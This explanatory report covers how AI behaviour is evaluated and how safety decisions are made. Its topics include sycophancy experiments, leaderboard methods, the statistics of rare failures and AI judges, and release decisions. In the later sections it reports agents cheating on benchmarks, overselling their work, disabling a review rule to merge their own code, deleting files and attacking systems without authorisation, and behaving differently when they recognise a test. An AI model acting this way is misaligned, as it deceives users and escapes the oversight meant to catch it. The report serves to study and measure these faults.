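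The most important promise was to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This policy would have changed the April decision if managers had taken the testers' concerns seriously enough. The volunteer phase is less reassuring, because people who sign up to try a new model may like the same flattery that other users liked. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) expected targeted fixes to help only a little and said a full solution would need larger changes to training.

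### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

Controlled experiments can compare a sycophantic model with a less agreeable one on the same task. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

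The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

In the live experiment, people who talked to the supportive version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

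These results are good evidence that agreement affects people's judgement, but weaker evidence that people prefer a worse answer. The model in the other group was told to find fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have rated that model lower because its criticism was unfair. The experiment with imagined disputes partly avoids this problem because the critical response matched the community's verdict. That experiment found the same 9% difference in quality ratings.

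Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a model with no special instructions. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas and tested each on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. The table compares each persona's ratings, on 5-point scales, with those of the objective persona, which they told to put accuracy before agreement.

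| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

All four versions of the model did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions without pressure, so the instructions changed how the model responded to disagreement, not its knowledge. People liked the objective persona least, but they didn't like either sycophantic persona significantly more than the ordinary model.

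Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. The policy questions had no correct answers, so participants couldn't benefit from the objective persona's accuracy and may have disliked its manner. In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on two emails. Those with the objective persona added more words to their drafts, but an AI grader's quality scores for the final emails did not differ significantly. Sycophancy may do more damage when users start with mistaken beliefs. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that novices in a problem-solving experiment moved more of their wrong beliefs towards the truth when they used a less sycophantic chatbot.

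*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the usual worry. In the study, 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

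The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without AI. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Apparently the useful information in its responses outweighed the slant. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

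These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. People preferred a supportive model to one that opposed them, but making an ordinary model more sycophantic either didn't improve its ratings or lowered them. Approval may therefore rise with agreeableness up to roughly that of current models and then level off. If so, training on approval wouldn't make models ever more sycophantic, but it could keep them sycophantic enough to abandon many correct answers under pressure, as GPT-5.4-mini does.

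### Arena's factuality leaderboard

Arena's voters also have trouble judging accuracy, because few of them will check every claim in two responses. On 14 July 2026 Arena added an optional factuality setting to its text and search leaderboards. For this setting, Arena takes a random sample of comparisons, splits each response into individual claims, and keeps the claims that someone could verify online. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.

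The average probabilities for the two responses become a soft vote:

A's share of the win = σ((A's average − B's average)/*T*),

where σ turns a difference into a win probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Arena sets *T* so that these votes vary as much as human ones. If *T* were 0.1, for example, averages of 0.92 and 0.84 would give A 0.69 of a win. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true overall and loses when they are false, so a model can never lose a factuality vote by saying too little.

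The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry fit that minimises

0.75 × loss on human votes + 0.25 × loss on factuality votes,

plus a small penalty on large scores. Suppose A wins 60% of the human votes against B but only 40% of the factuality votes. For two models, and with each loss averaged over its votes, the fitted win rate is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. A's lead falls from 70 points to 35.

The 25% weight can easily reorder models that voters rate about equally, but it has much less effect on a clear favourite's position. A would lose a 10-point lead if it won less than about 46% of the factuality votes, but it would have to win less than 20% to lose a 70-point lead. Arena says the weight makes it practically impossible for an inaccurate model to come first, but that depends on how far ahead the model is.

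Arena checked more than 2 million claims and rated 87% of those in its text comparisons as true. As factuality counted for more in the rankings, models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI rose or stayed level, while those from Anthropic and Google fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation, so the votes alone would have been a poor guide to the models' accuracy.

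The factuality score also has limits. Averaging gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong date of birth. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. The checkers are also AI systems, so their sensitivity and specificity matter as much as they do for any AI judge.

A good factuality score also doesn't rule out sycophancy. If a user asks about a reckless business plan, a model can call it brilliant without making any claim that could be checked online. Arena's method skips opinions like this, so it would probably have missed much of what was wrong with the GPT-4o update.

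### Should developers override what users choose?

One argument for respecting users' choices is that they often know what they need better than a developer does. Someone grieving, for example, may want comfort rather than a critique. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued its validation and used it as an accessible form of therapy, while others complained that they could no longer trust its assessments. A company that trains its model to resist users' wishes also imposes on millions of people its own idea of what is good for them. Naveed and Fain's writing study gives this argument some support, since participants disliked the objective persona in discussions and the emails it helped write were no better.

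The opposing argument is that a choice based on a false belief is poor evidence of what someone wants. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. A person who votes for a confident but wrong answer usually doesn't know it is wrong, so the vote doesn't show that they chose to give up truthfulness.

People sometimes regret following advice they had liked. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the model might distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depended on their values. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, such cases got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Yet some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later said that the words weren't really theirs. Sharma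 and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, note that the high ratings could reflect either a short-term preference or a lasting wish to defer to the model.

A worse answer can also harm people other than the person who prefers it. When a model persuades someone not to apologise, the friend who is owed the apology doesn't get to rate the answer.

Developers therefore have the strongest case for correcting factual errors and advice that affects others, and the weakest for correcting tone. A developer can let users choose a warm or blunt personality while requiring both to flag false claims. For harder cases, it could show people the relevant facts and ask them to vote again. If they still choose the same response, the developer has much less reason to override them.

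### Delayed ratings

Asking for a rating later gives users time to learn whether the advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this with shopping assistants in *RLHS* (2025). A simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the assistant knew which of three options had it. The customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, it was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when another product with the feature sold for £400 scored 0.8.

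Suppose the customer wants an 8K television and none of the three is 8K. An honest assistant disappoints the customer, who buys nothing and gets a true benefit of 0, while an assistant that falsely claims a television is 8K gets a high rating but leaves the customer with a true benefit of −1. When Liang and colleagues trained an assistant on immediate ratings, it learned to make such false claims, and satisfaction rose while true benefit fell below zero. When the customer rated the assistant after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, both rose.

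Delaying the ratings works because an assistant's response can change what the customer expects, but not what the television can do. Most of the customers in this research were language models, although the assistant trained on delayed ratings also did better in an online study with real people. Shopping is an easy case, since the customer soon finds out whether the television is 8K. A delay may help less when a chatbot has convinced someone that they were right in a quarrel, because they may still believe it a month later.

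Real delayed ratings are also harder to collect. If only one user in ten answers a follow-up question, the margin of error is about three times as wide, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Counting returning users is easier, but it doesn't measure considered preference. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy itself made people more willing to come back.

### Expert raters and separate questions

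Experts can catch errors that users don't notice, and someone reading another person's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery. But experts can read only a small sample. If a serious fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, an expert who reads 100 ordinary conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Experts are more useful when they grade responses to prompts chosen to bring out the fault, such as ones where the user insists on something false. In April 2025, OpenAI had experienced testers, but its release process didn't include a test of this kind.

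A cheaper remedy is to ask ordinary users a more specific question. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) had people rate the sycophancy of chatbots designed to be high or low in it. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random rating from the high group would exceed one from the low group about 95% of the time. Real updates may change sycophancy more subtly. Still, in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people writing freely about the sycophantic and critical models described them as objective about equally often. A direct question may therefore bring out a judgement that people don't volunteer.

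Separate scores for approval, accuracy and sycophancy let a developer see when one improves while another gets worse. Combining them into a weighted average, as Arena does with factuality, lets high approval make up for poor accuracy, which suits a buyer who accepts some errors in exchange for more helpful responses. Setting a minimum for each score prevents that trade-off and suits a developer who has decided that some behaviour is unacceptable however much users like it.

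## How do graded evaluations enter safety decisions?

A developer that sets a minimum standard for a model's behaviour needs to know how often the model might fall short of it. A ranking is not enough, because the best of several models may still be unacceptable. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an 11% probability of cheating, and Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. The ranking is enough to choose between the two, but a company that wants to leave Opus 5.5 unsupervised on similar tasks still has to decide whether it can accept cheating on about one in nine.

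A measured rate of harm can fall below a safety limit even when the true rate is above it. Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it does something harmful in fewer than 1% of sessions, and a test finds 2 harmful sessions in 300. The measured rate is 0.7%, but if the true rate were 2.1%, a test of this size would still find two or fewer harmful sessions 5% of the time. That 2.1% is a 95% upper bound, roughly the highest rate consistent with the result. Over a million sessions, the difference between 0.7% and 2.1% is about 14,000 harmful sessions. Releasing a harmful agent usually does more damage than delaying a safe one, so the developer should compare the upper bound with the limit.

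### How much does a clean test show?

Tests for serious harm often find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 trials with no failures, and each failure would raise the bound.

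| Failures found | Upper bound | With 300 trials | With 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 3.5% | 0.35% |

A developer who asks about one kind of failure can use only a fraction of a large test set. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. If a model passed all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.33% overall, but about 2% for any single category if the categories were equal in size.

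The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Do and colleagues tested smolagents, a coding agent, with GPT-5 as its model. On tasks that asked it to write code, it never deleted a file without permission. Their percentages imply about 600 such tasks, so the upper bound on the deletion rate is 0.5%. On file-management tasks, the same agent made unrequested deletions 24% of the time. The coding result was correct, but anyone who used it to judge whether the agent could safely tidy a folder would have been badly wrong.

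### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

When a test finds no failures, the usual standard error for the failure rate is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the model were known to be perfectly safe. With one failure in 100 trials, the usual interval runs from −1% to 3%, while an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.03% to 5.4%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as normally distributed, are too narrow for small test sets. For example, a model with a true failure rate of 2% will pass 100 trials without a failure 13% of the time. Each time, the usual 95% interval will exclude the true rate, which should happen only 5% of the time.

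An analyst can replace the normal approximation with exact binomial intervals or a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a range of plausible rates and updates it with the results. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, a test with no failures in *n* trials gives an upper bound of about 3/(*n* + 1), almost the same as the rule of three's 3/*n*. When failures are rare, the normal approximation is unreliable even with a few hundred trials. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test with 1,000 trials finds no failures 37% of the time, and the normal approximation then gives an interval containing only zero.

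### Repeated runs and new situations

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers results from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 runs would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios repeatedly or given partial marks.

Repeated runs of the same scenario may not be independent, which makes the effective number of trials unclear. Suppose an agent runs each of 25 scenarios 40 times and fails in 8 of the 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.4%. But suppose all 8 failures came from one scenario, where the agent failed a fifth of the time. Since 1 of the 25 scenarios triggered the fault, the share of new situations that would trigger it could be as high as 17.6%. If the agent also failed a fifth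 of the time in those situations, its failure rate across all new situations could be as high as about 3.5%. Testing new scenarios would change that figure much more than another 1,000 runs of the same 25, which would barely affect it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, its statistical guidance of 2026. NIST separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger population of questions that the set represents. The second has a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. NIST recommends stating which of the two an evaluation estimates, and shows how to estimate them with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version for failures,

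log-odds of failure = the model's general tendency + an effect for the scenario,

where the scenario effects follow a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. A wide spread means that new scenarios could produce very different results.

A safety decision almost always concerns the larger population of scenarios, since users won't repeat the ones in the test. But the method can't make the test scenarios representative of that population. If the developer wrote them all by imagining what might go wrong, the estimate applies only to other scenarios that developer might have imagined. Twenty-five scenarios with a handful of failures also provide too little information to estimate the spread well.

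### When most of the flags are wrong

Finding failures in thousands of transcripts usually requires an AI judge. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts (0.1%) are bad, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 90 | 10 |
| Acceptable transcripts | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. The judge is wrong about just 1% of acceptable transcripts, but there are 999 of those for every bad one. In general,

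share of flags that are correct = *θq*₁/[*θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀)],

where *θ* is the share of bad transcripts, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. For half the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be 99.91%. A developer who reported the raw flag rate would put the problem at 1.1%, about eleven times its true size.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates, is fragile here. If the developer estimated the judge's specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. Prediction-powered inference also works poorly, because 300 randomly chosen human labels would include no bad transcript 74% of the time.

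Human reviewers can fix the estimate by reading some transcripts from each side of the judge's verdict:

bad share = (share flagged × bad share among reviewed flags) + (share not flagged × bad share among reviewed transcripts without flags).

If reviewers read all 1,089 flagged transcripts, they would find the 90 bad ones among them and establish that at least 0.09% of the whole set is bad. To estimate how many bad transcripts the judge missed, they also need to read a random sample of the other 98,911. If they read 1,000 of these, they will find no bad ones about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts could then be bad, which puts the upper bound for the whole set at 0.39%. If they read 10,000, they would typically find one bad transcript, and the bound for the whole set would fall to about 0.14%.

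The judge is therefore much better at finding bad transcripts than at showing that few remain. If the reviewers had ignored it and read 2,089 transcripts at random, they would typically have found only two bad ones, but the upper bound would have been 0.30%. The bound was higher with the judge because more than half of their reading went into checking flags. A judge that scores each transcript for suspicion is more useful, because reviewers can concentrate on those that scored just below the threshold for flagging and sample the rest lightly. Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly marked 1% of acceptable transcripts as bad would report about ten false cases in a sample of 1,000, so a second person should check every transcript marked as bad.

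A search can also miss cases outside the material it covers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the scan had left out other transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged transcripts among the original 141,000 would not have revealed it.

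### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The list is evidence that such behaviour occurs, but it can't give a rate because nobody knows how many sessions the cases came from.

For a 2026 study of coding agents, researchers collected 8,600 transcripts from SWE-chat, a public dataset of real coding sessions, and from their own internal work. They looked for two behaviours, overselling success and evading monitors, and wrote a detailed rubric for each.

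The judge checks for overselling by listing the agent's claims about its work and comparing each with the record. It flags a claim if the record contradicts it, or if the agent claimed to have verified something it never tested. In one case, the agent used a broken tool to ask the user questions, got sixteen blank answers, and wrote up specific product decisions as if the user had made them.

For monitor evasion, the judge identifies a check on the agent's work, such as a required review, and decides whether the check applied, whether the agent weakened it, and whether the user had knowingly allowed the agent to do so. One agent switched off the rule requiring review of changes to a project's main branch, merged its own work, then switched the rule back on. This still counts as evasion under the rubric because restoring the rule doesn't undo the missed review.

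Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and a case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. The researchers tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases it rated severe, compared results with a small set of human labels and revised the rubrics' wording. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict before deciding whether to overturn it. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%.

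Removing false alarms was necessary at rates this low. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, those errors could have accounted for more than half of either figure. But the second model reviewed only the severe cases, so it could only lower the count. The researchers also found it harder to detect lies of omission, which require checking a whole transcript for something the agent should have done. The results are therefore closer to a count of clear cases than to an upper bound.

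The rates also do not describe coding sessions in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions where evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%. People had also used different models for different work, so the researchers warn against comparing the models' rates.

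### Agent Arena and the Alignment Index

Arena makes such comparisons fairer by choosing the model at random. Arena (2026) introduced Agent Arena in June for people who give agents real work, such as writing code or researching a topic. In one week, users set 160,480 tasks. They don't vote between two responses. Arena measures what happened in each session, then estimates

effect of a model = average outcome if that model ran every session − average outcome under a baseline mix of models.

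Random assignment keeps any model from systematically getting easier tasks or more patient users. If Arena assigns some models more often than others, it weights each session by the model's share of the baseline mix divided by the model's chance of being selected. It also gives recent sessions more weight.

The original ranking averaged five signals. Three came from users and recorded whether they marked a task as a success, whether they praised or complained, and whether they accepted the agent's attempt to fix a mistake. The other two were how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist. Arena revised the signals in November, and by 22 November its coding ranking covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led by 107 points, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first for completing tasks,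 one of the index's four signals.

These effects are relative to the mix of models being compared, so they can't serve as safety limits. Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 70% and 60% of sessions. Against a baseline that weights the models equally, the first has an effect of +10 points. If Arena adds a fourth model that succeeds 40% of the time, the first model's effect rises to +17.5 points without any change in its behaviour.

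Users' reactions also miss failures that users don't notice. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone but present the whole job as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Users may well mark such a task as a success if they believe the agent.

The Alignment Index, which Arena announced on 8 October 2026, checks for this kind of problem. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported running checks that they hadn't run.

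An even split would give each model about 3,300 sessions, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about half a percentage point if the sessions are independent and the grading is accurate. A model with no failures would have an upper bound of 0.09% on its failure rate. To use the index in a safety decision, a developer would need the underlying rate of each kind of failure and the grader's sensitivity and specificity. With only a high position on the index, the developer would face the same difficulty as with CheatBench's 11%.

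Using real sessions to decide whether to release an agent is also risky, because a harmful agent can do damage while people are evaluating it. Developers therefore have to do much of their testing in simulations.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a simulation if it works out that it is in one. Let *r* be the share of test scenarios that the model recognises. Then

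measured failure rate = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it doesn't).

If a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but fails 1% of the time otherwise, its measured failure rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the rate users would see. Observing no failures in 3,000 trials would normally give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model recognised 80% of the trials, only about 600 were informative. The bound is then 0.5%, and there is no bound if the model recognised every trial.

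Nobody can observe *r* directly. Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Different measures can also conflict. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found this model mentioned being in a test more often than its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

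Petrova and Burden had people rate the scenarios for realism, which removes the obviously artificial ones. A model may still recognize others as tests from clues that people overlook. The coding-agent study avoided this problem by using sessions that weren't tests.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but harmless, and went ahead. A model might attack targets more readily if it believes they are fake. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the results, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions. That is reasonable, because a model that attacks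 whenever it thinks a target is fake will sometimes be wrong.

A small test could easily miss a rare warning sign. thezvi's *Misaligned!* quotes Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, on an unexpected finding about the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In about 1 or 2 of every 1,000 runs, the model reasoned about how its current actions might become training data and change its future behaviour. Apollo considers this worrying because a model would need such reasoning to fake good behaviour effectively during training.

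### Anthropic's risk assessments

Developers combine these results with other evidence in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its argument about sabotage by the company's models partly on alignment tests and partly on prior expectations. Those expectations draw on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it would be to produce a subtly misaligned model by accident.

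Some tests look for concerning behaviour without aiming to estimate how often it occurs. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic looked for the most concerning actions the models might take. An investigator who keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves has shown that the behaviour is possible. The share of attempts that succeed depends on the investigator's skill as well as on the model, so it isn't an estimate of how often users will encounter the behaviour.

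Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) bases its assessment of alignment risk on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already judged to be very low. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Such comparisons save work and make sense for similar models, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the second.

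The first disclosure about Claude's unauthorised access to other systems came six days later. In its next system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic was right to give a few incidents more weight than many reassuring test results, because the incidents were evidence that the tests had missed something. But there is no formula for how far four incidents should move a rating, so the change from "very low" to "low" was a judgement. Another assessor could have accepted the same facts and chosen a different rating. Readers could check the judgement more easily if Anthropic gave a probability range for each rating and listed the findings that would change it.

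### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI's results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

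Both findings could be correct. OpenAI's simulation used everyday work, while AISI chose tasks in which an attack was a tempting way to succeed, and ran them without OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI also counted only completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had completed 97% of its attempts and Sol 21%, AISI would have reported the same figures. A model can therefore become more dangerous by becoming more capable, even if it is no more willing to break rules. Eastern Eye also gives a rate of 0% for the older GPT-5.5, but from a smaller set of tests. Without the number of runs, readers can't calculate an upper bound for that rate.

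Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

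OpenAI explained the decision by describing these faults, but didn't give failure rates, confidence intervals or the threshold for passing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model clearly failed or whether its measured failure rate was acceptable but the upper bound of the confidence interval was too high. They also can't tell how much of the change from GPT-6 Astra was due to chance.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model had improved in other ways, becoming more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes OpenAI as having to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Better measurement would give more precise estimates of both rates, but someone would still have to decide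 how many abandoned tasks are as bad as one unauthorised action. OpenAI blocked the release over a safety concern despite the model's improvements, whereas with GPT-4o in 2025 it had let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

A strict standard will also block some models that are safe enough, particularly when the test has few trials. Suppose the upper bound on the failure rate must be below 1%, and a model's true failure rate is 0.5%. With 300 trials, the model passes only if it never fails, which happens 22% of the time. With 3,000 trials, it can fail up to 20 times and still pass, which happens about 92% of the time. Running more trials therefore lets a developer reject fewer safe models without lowering its standard.

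OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model. Repeatedly testing new versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests up to five such versions and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing one is about 22%. Training against the same scenarios would make a pass even less informative. As with private variants on Arena, the remedy is to choose a version first and then test it once on new material.
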